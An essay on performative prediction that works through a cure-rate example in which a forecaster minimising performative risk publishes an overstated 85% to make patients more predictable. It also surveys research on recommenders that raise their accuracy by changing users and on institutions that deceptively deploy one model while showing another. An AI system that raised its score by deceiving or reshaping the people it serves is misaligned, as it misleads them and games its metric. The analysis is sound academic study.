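# Whether Minimising Performative Risk Is Deliberate Manipulation

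## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A performative prediction is one that affects the outcome or population it is about. When a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a side road, drivers turn onto it and the road fills up. When a bank rates an applicant as likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A rain forecast is not performative, because people's reactions to it don't affect whether it rains. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologise", carries out an act instead of describing one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, which opens with the bank example.

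Predictions like these make it hard to grade a forecaster, because the usual grade compares the prediction with an outcome that the prediction helped to produce. A forecaster can do well by describing people accurately or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Performative risk is a forecaster's expected error on the population that the forecaster's own predictions produce. An algorithm that minimises it will describe people more accurately or change them, whichever lowers the error. It is disputed whether changing people in this way is manipulation and, if so, whether it is deliberate.

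### Public predictions that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, his reason was that any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. A forecaster can try to allow for this reaction, but people then react to the corrected forecast, which needs another correction, and so on with no obvious end.

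Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, and Herbert Simon did so in a separate paper the same year. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and have no effect on events, from public ones, which reach people who may act on them. They asked whether a public prediction can still come true when it changes the course of events.

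The outcome p depends on the published prediction P through a response function R, so p = R(P). A public prediction is correct, and self-confirming, if R(P) = P, so that the outcome equals the published number after people react to it. The 1954 result is that at least one such prediction exists if the outcome has fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

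The proof is simple for a single quantity, such as the vote share in Simon's election example. Let P be the share that a pollster announces for a candidate, and R(P) the share the candidate then gets. Voters may shift towards the leading party, which Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues call the bandwagon effect in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, or towards the trailing one, the underdog effect. In either case, R(P) cannot be below P when P is 0%, or above P when P is 100%. Provided R(P) changes without jumps as P rises from 0% to 100%, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that the two are equal for at least one value of P. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many quantities at once.

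The argument does not depend on which way voters lean or how strongly. Suppose an electorate always does the reverse of what it hears, so that R(P) = 1 − P. If the forecast is 30%, the candidate gets 70%, and if it is then corrected to 70%, she gets 30%. The corrections alternate between these two figures forever, yet a forecast of 50% comes true at once. So a self-confirming prediction can exist even when trial and error fails to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had confused the existence of such a prediction with the success of trial and error, by reading their theorem as a claim that a sequence of falsified forecasts gradually approaches a correct one.

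Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know R to compute the self-confirming value, and that R includes how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer setting, a general model of exchange under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's proof really depends on prior assumptions about social life, not on mathematics.

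Continuity is one assumption that can fail. For example, a hall might fill completely whenever the published forecast is below half full and stay empty otherwise, so no single forecast would come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, addresses this by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the forecasts average 50% and the hall is full half the time, so attendance also averages 50%. A checker who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten per cent will find no fault, but one who separates the 49% forecasts from the 51% forecasts will. More generally, for a chosen collection of checks and any response, however discontinuous, an algorithm can find a randomised predictor that approximately passes those checks. In many cases this is no harder than ordinary learning from fixed data.

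That mostly settles the question of 1954, but not whether a forecast that comes true is the best one to publish. Perdomo argues that often it is not.

### The distribution map and performative risk

The economists of 1954 considered one central forecast about an aggregate, such as a price. A machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person based on their features, and it may be too simple to fit everyone. Perdomo and colleagues built a framework for this case. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters.

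D(θ) can differ from the old distribution in people's outcomes, as with the bank's interest rates, or in their features. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after discovering that the number of books at home helps to predict a student's success. The framework doesn't require knowing how the change happens, but it does assume that the population has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times.

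Next comes a loss, a number for how badly a model predicts one data point. The average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D is its risk, written Risk(θ, D). Ordinary machine learning takes D as given and looks for the θ with the lowest risk. Performative risk puts the model's own distribution in that slot:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ appears both as the model that makes the predictions and as the cause of the data. This gives two notions of a good model, depending on whether we let both occurrences vary.

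A stable point is a model θₛ that is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ

A performative optimum is a model θₒ with the lowest performative risk of all:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ

The two definitions differ in their right-hand sides. A stable point has to do at least as well as every alternative model on the population the stable point produced, while a performative optimum has to do at least as well as each alternative would do on the population that alternative would have produced. If predictions have no effect on anyone, D is constant and both definitions reduce to ordinary supervised learning. Otherwise, the optimum can have lower performative risk than any stable point and can never have higher.

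Stable points are also where retraining stops. In retraining, a firm deploys a model, collects the data that result, fits a new model to them, and repeats:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

If the new model is the same as the old one, the firm has reached a stable point, so it can check for stability using only data it already has. Retraining does reach a stable point under suitable conditions on the loss and on D. Checking for optimality is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, because it depends on how every other model would have performed on a population that nobody has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data the firm gets back never give it a reason to change the model, even though another model may have a lower loss.

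### Learning and steering

Suppose that some model φ is in use today, and a firm is thinking of replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of θ into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on the current population, and lowering it is learning in the usual sense. The bracket is the change in that loss when the population moves from D(φ) to D(θ), and lowering the loss this way is steering. When the bracket is negative, the new model has a lower loss on D(θ) than on D(φ).

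As they say, the equation is a tautology, because it adds a quantity and takes it away again. But it can be used to measure how much of a model's good score came from describing people and how much from changing them. Steering is always measured relative to a status quo, φ, and a different status quo can give a different amount.

A forecast can steer outcomes without being false. If patients were so suggestible that any published cure rate came true, a doctor could announce either 50% or 100% and be exactly right. Both forecasts would be self-confirming and stable. But at 50% the doctor could not tell which half would recover, so the expected squared error would be 0.25, while at 100% it would be zero. Perdomo proves more generally that a predictor can pass every calibration check and still have the highest possible performative risk, while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

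This also shows why the issue did not come up in the 1954 setting. The outcome there was a definite number, so a self-confirming prediction had no error and no other prediction could do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the gap between stability and optimality in machine learning to models that cannot fit the data perfectly. Chance alone can create the same gap, because even a forecaster who knows the exact probability that a patient will recover cannot say whether the patient will, and the remaining error depends on that probability.

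### A published cure rate

Real patients are less suggestible than that, and a milder case brings out the conflict better. A health agency publishes a cure rate for a drug. Because of the placebo effect, patients who expect the drug to work recover somewhat more often. If the forecast had no influence, 70% of them would recover. With the influence, a published rate q yields a true rate p:

p = 0.64 + 0.3(q − 0.5)

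Equivalently, p = 0.70 + 0.3(q − 0.70), so the true rate moves three tenths of the way from 70% towards whatever the agency publishes. This is positive feedback, since a higher forecast raises the outcome.

The example is a case of the model in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025), which also uses drug efficacy as an illustration. The paper measures probabilities from one half, so the 70% here is 0.2 in its notation, and the strength of the response, α, is 0.3. The biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues gives the same figures with a baseline bias of 0.14 and a performative strength of 0.3.

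The "model" is now a single number, q, and D(q) is a population in which each patient recovers with probability p. Count a recovery as 1 and a failure as 0, and score the agency by squared error. A patient who recovers costs it (1 − q)², and a patient who does not costs it q². The expected error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

For the stable prediction, set the published rate equal to the true one. Then q = 0.49 + 0.3q, so 0.7q = 0.49 and q = 0.70. The agency publishes 70%, and 70% of patients recover. Its expected error is

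0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.210

Retraining leads to the same figure. If an agency began by publishing 50%, 64% would recover. If it then published 64%, 68.2% would recover. By publishing each new result as its next prediction, the agency would approach 70%.

For the performative optimum, put p = 0.49 + 0.3q into the error formula before minimising, so that the effect of the forecast on patients is part of the sum. The error becomes

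0.4q² − 0.68q + 0.49

which is lowest at q = 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The agency publishes 85%. The true rate rises to 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.745, or 74.5%, and the expected error is

0.745 × 0.15² + 0.255 × 0.85² = 0.0168 + 0.1842 = 0.201

Overstating the cure rate by 10.5 percentage points lowers the agency's error by 0.009, or about 4%. The error falls because the overstatement moves the recovery rate further from one half, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

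Splitting the error into learning and steering shows where the gain comes from. Take the population under the 70% forecast as the status quo, and compare four forecasts:

| Published rate | True rate | Learning term | Steering term | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 67% | 0.2200 | +0.0060 | 0.2260 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.2325 | −0.0315 | 0.2010 |
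| 100% | 79% | 0.3000 | −0.0900 | 0.2100 |

An 85% forecast is worse than a 70% forecast for the population as it stood, with an error of 0.2325 against 0.2100. But steering lowers the error by 0.0315, which more than makes up the difference. In the last row, an agency that promises everyone a cure, and is wrong about 21 patients in every hundred, gets the same score as an agency that publishes the truth.

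The choice of status quo also matters here. Suppose the agency has published 85% for years, so 74.5% of patients already recover. The steering term of the 85% forecast is then zero, because keeping it doesn't change the recovery rate. Switching to 70% would fit the present patients better, with a learning term of 0.192, but the recovery rate would then fall back to 70% and the error would rise to 0.210. The agency's records would not support the 85% forecast, however, because they would show a recovery rate of 74.5%. An analyst who kept refitting the forecast to the records would publish 74.5%, then about 71.4%, and gradually return to 70%.

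The result depends on when the scoring takes place. In this example the agency publishes once, patients react, and then someone computes the error. Tsoy and colleagues call this slow deployment, and give drug efficacy estimates as an example because new estimates have to wait for clinical trials. If the scoring took place before patients had reacted, an agency that published only once would do best by reporting the current rate, since its forecast would affect patients too late to improve its score. If the agency published a second time, its first forecast would affect its second score, and it would again have a reason to exaggerate.

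Tsoy and colleagues say that the exaggerated figure may make it harder for people to find the most effective drug on the market, but that it also raises the cure rate, which anyone fighting the disease would want. With the numbers used here, 45 more patients in every thousand recover. No other forecast does better by the agency's own measure. But the extra recoveries happen because patients believe a number that is false and remains false even after they believe it. This raises the question of whether the 85% forecast is a good prediction, a manipulation, or both.

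## The case that minimising performative risk is manipulation

In the cure-rate example, an agency that minimises performative risk publishes 85% although it can work out that only 74.5% of patients will recover. This appears to be a lie that improves the agency's score. Whether the charge of manipulation applies beyond this example depends on why the lie improves the score, which becomes clear once we decompose the squared error.

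### Error and uncertainty

The agency's expected error, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², multiplies out to q² − 2pq + p, where q is the published rate and p the true one. Adding and subtracting p² gives

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the prediction error, which is zero when the agency publishes the true rate. The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains even then. It is highest when half the patients recover and zero when all or none do. Tsoy and colleagues prove the same result in their own notation and call it the error-uncertainty tradeoff.

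When a forecast has no influence, p(1 − p) is a constant and the agency can lower its error only by bringing q closer to p. So squared error normally rewards honesty. But when p depends on q, the agency can also lower the uncertainty, by moving patients towards whichever outcome is already more common. Compared with the 70% forecast, the 85% forecast raises the prediction error from 0 to 0.011 but lowers the uncertainty from 0.210 to 0.190.

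A small exaggeration can reduce uncertainty by more than it increases error. Suppose the agency starts at the honest 70% and adds one percentage point. The recovery rate rises to 70.3%, so the forecast is wrong by 0.7 points, which adds about 0.00005 to the error. The uncertainty falls by about 0.0012, roughly 25 times as much. The added error grows with the square of the overstatement, while the reduction in uncertainty is roughly proportional to it. Under positive feedback, a small enough exaggeration therefore always lowers performative risk, however weak the forecast's influence, unless the outcome is exactly as likely as not.

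Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) retell the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues with loan applicants in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, which makes it easier to see whom the exaggeration harms. One kind of applicant is more likely to repay than the other. With the same numbers as the cure-rate example, honest scores would be 70% for the stronger kind and 30% for the weaker. A lender that minimises performative risk gives them 85% and 15% instead, and the true repayment rates become 74.5% and 25.5%.

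So in every thousand stronger applicants, 45 more repay, and in every thousand weaker applicants, 45 more default. The lender's error falls by the same amount for both groups. The patients in the drug example were lucky that recovery was the more common outcome. If the drug had cured only 30% of them, the same calculation would have led the agency to understate the cure rate, and fewer of them would have recovered.

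### How large the exaggeration gets

Tsoy and colleagues give general formulas for this effect. As before, α is the strength of the influence, which was 0.3 in the cure-rate example. Let s be the uninfluenced rate minus one half. If α is between 0 and ½, and the best forecast is short of 0% or 100%, then

bias = α(1 − α)s / (1 − 2α)

shift = α²s / (1 − 2α)

The bias is the published rate minus the true rate, and the shift is the true rate minus what it would have been without any influence. Both have the same sign as s, so the forecaster exaggerates whatever tendency is already there. Both also grow quickly as α approaches ½, because of the denominator. For a drug that would cure 60% of patients without any influence, the formulas give these forecasts:

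| Strength of influence (α) | Published rate | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

When the forecaster has little influence, it misinforms people far more than it changes them. At α = 0.1, the bias in its forecast is nine times the shift it causes.

Once α reaches ½, an extreme forecast is always best. To see why, substitute the response into the squared error and measure the forecast from one half, as θ. Apart from a constant, the error is

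(1 − 2α)θ² − 2(1 − α)sθ

For α below ½, this curve is a valley, with its lowest point at the formula's answer or, if that is out of range, at 0% or 100%. Above ½ it is a hill, and at exactly ½ it is a straight line, so in both cases the lowest point is at one end of the range. Suppose α = ½ and a drug cures 51% of patients unaided. The agency would announce that it cures everyone, and 75.5% would recover. If the drug cured 49% unaided, the agency would announce that it cures nobody, and 24.5% would recover. The two drugs are almost equally good, but the agency's forecasts give one about three times the recovery rate of the other.

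One might hope that an agency which publishes year after year would drift back to the truth. An agency that simply retrains does, but one that minimises performative risk does not. Tsoy and colleagues extend the model to an endless series of forecasts and find that, where the forecasts settle down short of the extremes, a bias remains permanently. It follows from their formulas that the published figure's distance from one half is overstated by a fixed share of itself:

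long-run bias = α / (1 − γβ) × (published rate − ½)

Here β is the weight of one year's recovery rate in the next year's, and γ is the weight the agency gives to next year's error relative to this year's. If β is zero, nothing carries over and the agency repeats the one-year exaggeration forever. If something does carry over, exaggerating now also makes next year's patients more predictable, so the agency gains more from it. For the original drug, with α = 0.3, if β is 0.21 and γ is 0.9, the agency ends up publishing 99.6% every year while about 81% of patients recover.

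Tsoy and colleagues themselves use the word "manipulate" for the case where an agency publishes twice and is scored before people react. They write that the long-term loss gives the agency an incentive to "actively manipulate the mean", even at the expense of its short-term loss. In the cure-rate example, with γ at 0.9 and nothing carried over, the agency would first publish 75.9% while 70% of patients were recovering, which would raise its first error by 0.0035. The recovery rate would then rise to 71.8%, and the agency would report it honestly, with an error 0.0074 lower than if it had told the truth from the start.

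That is a false statement, made at a loss now so that patients will be more predictable later, which resembles manipulation. But the quotation is limited evidence, because the agency manipulates a mean in that sentence, and statisticians often use the word for any intervention on a variable, without implying that anyone has been wronged.

The model is also limited to outcomes with two values, for which changing the average changes the uncertainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe other models in which predictions shift the average of some quantity but not its spread. A forecaster who predicts that average under squared error cannot reduce the uncertainty, so a self-confirming forecast, if there is one, is also the best forecast. The charge therefore holds only if predictions affect how much people's behaviour varies, as well as what they do on average.

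Tsoy and colleagues hope that their results hold more widely, at least qualitatively. The split into error and uncertainty applies to many distributions, and a straight line approximates any smooth response well if the response is weak enough. This supports the finding that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate a little. It gives much less support to the result about 100% forecasts, which mostly arise when the influence is strong. The straight line also implies that patients believe the agency as much after years of false figures as they did at the start. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and colleagues (2024) in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the forecaster and so change the response.

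All of this concerns positive feedback. When feedback is negative, as with traffic forecasts, Tsoy and colleagues find that retraining shifts the population more than minimising performative risk does.

### Means and ends

The argument so far assumes that someone deliberately minimises performative risk. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make a similar charge about ordinary accuracy scores. Their example is a recommender system judged by how well it predicts what users will click. In many cases, including news recommendation, they consider it a form of cheating if the system raises its score by changing its users, because it then changes the task instead of solving it as intended. The designers cared how the system achieved accurate predictions, but their metric measured only accuracy. The researchers call this a specification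 problem, a mismatch between what a metric measures and what its designers meant.

The metric is hard to fix by adding what was left out. Krueger and colleagues think that listing every possible means and saying how desirable each one is would be intractable in real settings. Learning from human feedback is more promising but leaves a similar loophole, since a system that has to satisfy people's preferences can do so by changing those preferences.

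Krueger and colleagues' notion of cheating is broader than manipulation. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. A recommender's accuracy could then rise without any reader changing their mind, and it would be strange to say that the moderates who left had been manipulated. The word fits better when a system changes what a given reader believes or likes. They cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more accurate afterwards.

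The argument also doesn't transfer directly to performative risk, because it relies on a gap between what the designers wanted and what they wrote down. Performative risk explicitly includes the effect on people, through D(θ). If a firm knowingly adopts this objective, an algorithm that changes people is doing what the firm asked for, so we can't call it cheating. The complaint is then against the firm for choosing that objective.

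Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, aim the complaint at firms. Internet platforms sell predictions about their users to advertisers, insurers and others, who pay more for accurate ones. Data scientists normally treat the outcome as fixed and try to bring the prediction closer to it. A platform can also keep the prediction and use nudges, notifications or feed filtering to bring the user's behaviour closer to it. Shmueli and Tafti quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who worried that once Facebook has sold a prediction, it has "a financial interest in making it true".

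Their most extreme example is a stress-reduction app whose maker uses a platform's predictions of mental health risk. The app's maker wants high-risk users to get better, but the platform's predictions would be more accurate if those users got worse. If the platform pushed them to get worse, the users would suffer most, but the app's maker would also be misled, because accuracy that comes from pushing people may disappear when the maker uses the predictions.

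In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) mathematically derive a related result, a fundamental trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the forecaster's sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the forecaster's data are misleading.

Shmueli and Tafti show what a platform could gain by pushing people's behaviour toward its predictions, but they say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. The platform they describe can also influence people in many ways besides the prediction itself. An agency that can only publish a number lacks those other ways, and it can't exaggerate the number without increasing its prediction error.

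### Power over participants

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) treat the issue as one of power. They say a firm optimises ex ante when it fits a model to the data it already has, and ex post when it minimises performative risk. They prove that a firm with little power to change people can gain little by optimising ex post. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price, and a firm that can change people to a price maker.

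So a firm that gains much from optimising ex post must have power over the people it makes predictions about. Competition reduces that power. Hardt and colleagues show that many similar firms sharing a population equally end up close to a stable point, whereas if they colluded they would choose the same performative optimum as a monopoly. If a hundred agencies shared the audience in the cure-rate example, each would publish a figure very close to 70%, and only an agency with the audience to itself would publish 85%.

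They also show how participants can lose. Suppose a firm accepts applicants who score above some threshold, and half of the applicants who naturally score 600 are good risks. Applicants can raise their scores with effort, and each would raise theirs by up to 50 points to be accepted. If the firm ignores this and sets the threshold at 600, everyone who started at 550 or above gets in. If it optimises ex post, it sets the threshold at 650. Then only those who started at 600 or above get in, so the firm's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had reacted. But an applicant who started at 600 must spend as much effort as acceptance is worth to them.

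This is a real burden, and the firm imposes it by optimising ex post. Yet it would be odd to call this manipulation, since the threshold is public, applicants respond to it rationally, and nobody has said anything false. Researchers who study rules of this kind usually apply the term to the applicants, who alter their features to get a better decision. Hardt and colleagues themselves write that "harm and power are two distinct normative concepts", and that getting from power to harm takes further argument.

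### From profiting to manipulating

So a forecaster can profit from changing people without manipulating them, and it can also change them for their own good. Krueger and colleagues say that self-caused shifts "are not inherently bad", and give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision so that they can brake and avoid it. They also accept that people's preferences can change for good reasons, such as a sound argument. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a doctor who tries to help prevent a condition by predicting that someone will develop it.

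These examples show that a prediction can change people without manipulating them, but they are a weak defence of minimising performative risk. The collision alert is good because it prevents crashes, but whenever a driver heeds a warning, the system has predicted a collision that didn't happen. If its designers scored it by performative risk, they would count these successes as errors.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish good shifts from bad ones by whether they serve the system's intended goal. When accuracy is the only goal, the interests of the people who change are not part of it. Those people may benefit, as the patients did, or lose, as the weaker loan applicants did.

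The charge of manipulation is most convincing when the forecast is false. The doctor with perfectly suggestible patients steers them by announcing a 100% cure rate, but the announcement is true. An agency that publishes 85% tells patients something false, and it chose that figure for the effect of their believing it. The formulas of Tsoy and colleagues imply that minimising performative risk normally produces such forecasts under positive feedback.

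Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues apply the words "manipulation" and "deception" to a more blatant practice, in which an institution shows people one model and uses another. For example, a bank might publish a simple credit-scoring rule for applicants to follow but set loan terms with a different one. They prove that an institution can get a lower risk this way than at the performative optimum. In the cure-rate example, the agency would tell the public that the drug cures everyone, which would lead 79% of patients to recover, and would privately forecast 79%. Its prediction error would be zero, so its total error would be just the uncertainty, 0.166, compared with 0.201 at the performative optimum.

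An agency that is scored on the figure it publishes can't do this. Every exaggeration adds to its prediction error, so it stops at 85%. This restraint is a reason to think that minimising performative risk is less deceptive than using two models.

However, the difference is smaller than it looks, because the agency also has one figure for itself and another for the public. To calculate that 85% is optimal, it has to know how patients respond, and the same calculation gives the true rate of 74.5%.

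The agency might instead find the optimum by trial and error. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) describes a method that lowers performative risk without any model of how people respond, by deploying slightly different models and comparing the results. An agency could arrive at 85% this way without working out how its forecasts affect patients. But its own records would still contradict the figure, and it would have to keep publishing it anyway.

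## The case that it is only good prediction

The defence of minimising performative risk starts from the claim that if people will act on a forecast, their reaction is part of the future being forecast. A forecaster who ignores that reaction gets the future wrong. If reporting the present rate changes how people behave, the forecaster can end up in the same position as an agency that publishes an 85% cure rate, which has to keep publishing a figure that its own records contradict.

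Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) make this case for machine learning in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They treat performative risk as the true measure of a model because it is the loss a firm incurs after deployment. To lower it, a firm has to anticipate how people will respond, which it doesn't do if it only refits its model to past data. Perdomo (2025) goes further and says that a good predictor has to "actively *steer* the data". In his view, we make predictions about people to change things, as when we predict disease so that we can cure it.

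### A forecast that people react against

The cure-rate example supports the charge of manipulation better than the traffic example does, because the agency has an honest and harmless alternative. It can publish 70%, and 70% of patients will recover.

Suppose, adapting a case from Tsoy and colleagues, that a navigation service publishes the chance q that road A will be less busy than road B. Without a forecast, A would be the quieter road on 70% of evenings. The more strongly the service favours A, the more drivers take it, and the less likely A is to stay quiet. The true chance is

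p = 0.64 − 0.3(q − 0.5)

This is the cure-rate formula with the sign of the response reversed. It also equals 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × (1 − q), a weighted average of the chance without the forecast's influence (0.70) and one minus the forecast (1 − q).

A service that ignores its influence publishes 70%. A is then the quieter road on only 58% of evenings, so the forecast is wrong by 12 points. For a forecast that comes true, set q equal to p. Then 1.3q = 0.79, and q is about 60.8%. For the performative optimum, substitute p into the squared error, which becomes

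1.6q² − 1.88q + 0.79

and is lowest at q = 1.88 / 3.2 = 0.5875. The service publishes 58.75%, and A is quieter on about 61.4% of evenings.

| Published chance | True chance | Prediction error | Irreducible uncertainty | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% (ignores influence) | 58% | 0.0144 | 0.2436 | 0.2580 |
| 60.8% (comes true) | 60.8% | 0 | 0.2384 | 0.2384 |
| 58.75% (optimum) | 61.4% | 0.0007 | 0.2371 | 0.2378 |
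| 30% (leaves drivers alone) | 70% | 0.1600 | 0.2100 | 0.3700 |

Of the three services, the one that ignores its own influence moves the true chance the most, by 12 points, compared with about 9.2 for the forecast that comes true and 8.6 for the optimum. It also misinforms drivers the most. If it kept publishing each new result as its next forecast, its forecasts would go from 70% to 58%, then 61.6%, then 60.5%, and gradually settle at 60.8%, but they would mislead drivers until then.

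About 97% of the benefit of minimising performative risk comes from honestly correcting this mistake. Moving the forecast from 70% to 60.8% lowers the risk by 0.0196, and shading it further, to 58.75%, lowers the risk by less than 0.0007 more. In the cure-rate example, none of the benefit came from correcting a mistake, because the 70% forecast was already accurate.

The last row of the table shows a conflict between honesty and non-interference. A service that wants to leave the chance at 70% has to publish 30%, and so tell drivers that B is probably the quieter road when it knows that A is. Tsoy and colleagues note that under negative feedback no forecast can be unbiased and also leave the average unchanged.

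This depends on how people respond. If drivers reacted only to departures from the 70% they already expected, the formula would be p = 0.70 − 0.3(q − 0.70), and a forecast of 70% would be true and change nothing. But drivers would learn nothing from it. When a service tells drivers that a road is quieter than they thought, some of them will probably take that road. The service could avoid influencing them by staying silent, but then it would not be forecasting.

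### How badly a stable prediction can do

In the traffic example the stable forecast is almost as good as the optimum, but Miller and colleagues prove that a stable model can be far worse. For any gap, however large, they show that there is a problem whose only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model, exceeding the optimum's by at least that gap. This can happen even when the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, which normally makes learning easy.

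Their example has one data point, z, which moves in proportion to the model's parameter, so that z = εθ. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Take β and γ to be 1 and ε to be 0.8. For any fixed z the best θ equals z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.8. A firm that starts at 10 goes to 8, then 6.4, and eventually approaches the stable point at zero. But the performative risk is

−0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ²

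which is −30 when θ is 10, −19.2 when it is 8, and zero at the stable point. Each round of retraining makes the result worse, and the firm ends up with the worst model available. The further θ can range from zero, the larger the gap between the stable point and the optimum.

The proof is correct, but it says less about accuracy than it seems to. With these numbers, the loss is the same as

½(z − θ)² − ½z²

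The first term is ordinary squared error, and the second is a bonus for moving z away from zero. When a model has no effect on z, the bonus is a constant and doesn't affect learning. Here it is the only reason the stable point fails. Without it, the performative risk would be ½(0.2θ)², or 0.02θ², and the stable point would be the optimum. So the example shows that a stable model can do terribly on a loss that depends on what happens to the world, but not that a stable model can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

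For a yes-or-no outcome under squared error, an honest forecast has an error of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25, so no other forecast can beat it by more than that. An example from Perdomo nearly reaches this limit. The event happens one percentage point more often than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often if it is higher. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly above it will pass Perdomo's calibration checks with an error of about 0.25. One who publishes 0% or 100% is wrong about one case in a hundred, an error of 0.01. This supports the defence better than the first example does, because the forecaster removes nearly all the uncertainty by publishing a forecast that is only slightly false.

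The trade-off is not always so favourable. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the forecast does not affect the outcome's average, but a higher forecast increases its spread. Suppose the average is 10 and the standard deviation equals the published forecast. The stable forecast is 10, with a loss of 50 (half the squared error, as they define it). The optimal forecast is 5, with a loss of 25, but 5 is a worse answer than 10 for someone who wants to know the average.

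### Finding the optimum

A forecaster also has to find the optimum, which is usually harder than finding a stable point. In their main results, Miller and colleagues give conditions under which performative risk is convex. A convex risk has no separate dips where a search could get stuck, so a forecaster can reach the optimum through small improvements.

The conditions involve three quantities. γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the model's parameters change, β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move, and the sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. Earlier work had shown that retraining converges if ε is below γ/β. Miller and colleagues show that performative risk is convex if ε is at most half that, γ/(2β), and the response also satisfies a condition called mixture dominance. This condition concerns the population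 that results from deploying a model whose parameters are halfway between those of two others. For any fixed model, the average loss on that population must be no higher than on an equal mix of the populations the two other models would produce. The same must hold for every other weighting.

The cure-rate example meets this condition, and for squared error both γ and β are 2. The threshold for convexity is therefore ½, and the threshold for retraining is 1. Extreme forecasts become optimal at α = ½, but when α is between ½ and 1, an agency can still return to the truth by retraining.

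Miller and colleagues consider a forecast of the winning margin in an election, where predicting a large margin can put people off voting. If the forecast's parameters shift the margin linearly, performative risk under squared error is convex however strong the influence is. In a simulation of this kind with a sensitivity of 0.01, methods based on retraining came close to the optimum. With a sensitivity of 100 they made no progress, while a method that first estimated how outcomes respond to the forecast converged quickly.

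They also tested that method on a credit-scoring simulator, where it was clearly more accurate than retraining even at a sensitivity of 0.0001. An influence that weak should leave almost no difference between a stable model and an optimal one, so the gap in accuracy may be due more to how fast each algorithm learned.

A forecaster rarely knows exactly how people respond, but a rough idea may be enough. In *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, Lin and Zrnic (2024) study a method that deploys a range of models and records what happens, fits a simple description of the response to the records, and chooses the model that would be best if the description were correct. They prove that the chosen model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most twice the sum of the error from a wrong description and the error from limited data.

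However, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the published forecast is near the optimal one. Their example is a coin whose chance of heads rises along a curve with the forecast, θ, while the forecaster assumes a straight line. If the true chance is 0.5 + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², a forecaster with plenty of data fits a slope of 0.275 and publishes about 81%, but the optimum is 100%. The performative risks are 0.205 and 0.200, so the mistake shifts the forecast by 19 percentage points while barely changing the risk.

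The first step can itself do harm. In the coin example, the forecaster learns the response by publishing random figures between 0% and 100%. A drug agency that did this would give patients false cure rates to see how many recovered. It could reach the honest 70% by retraining, without the experiment.

### Changes that people want

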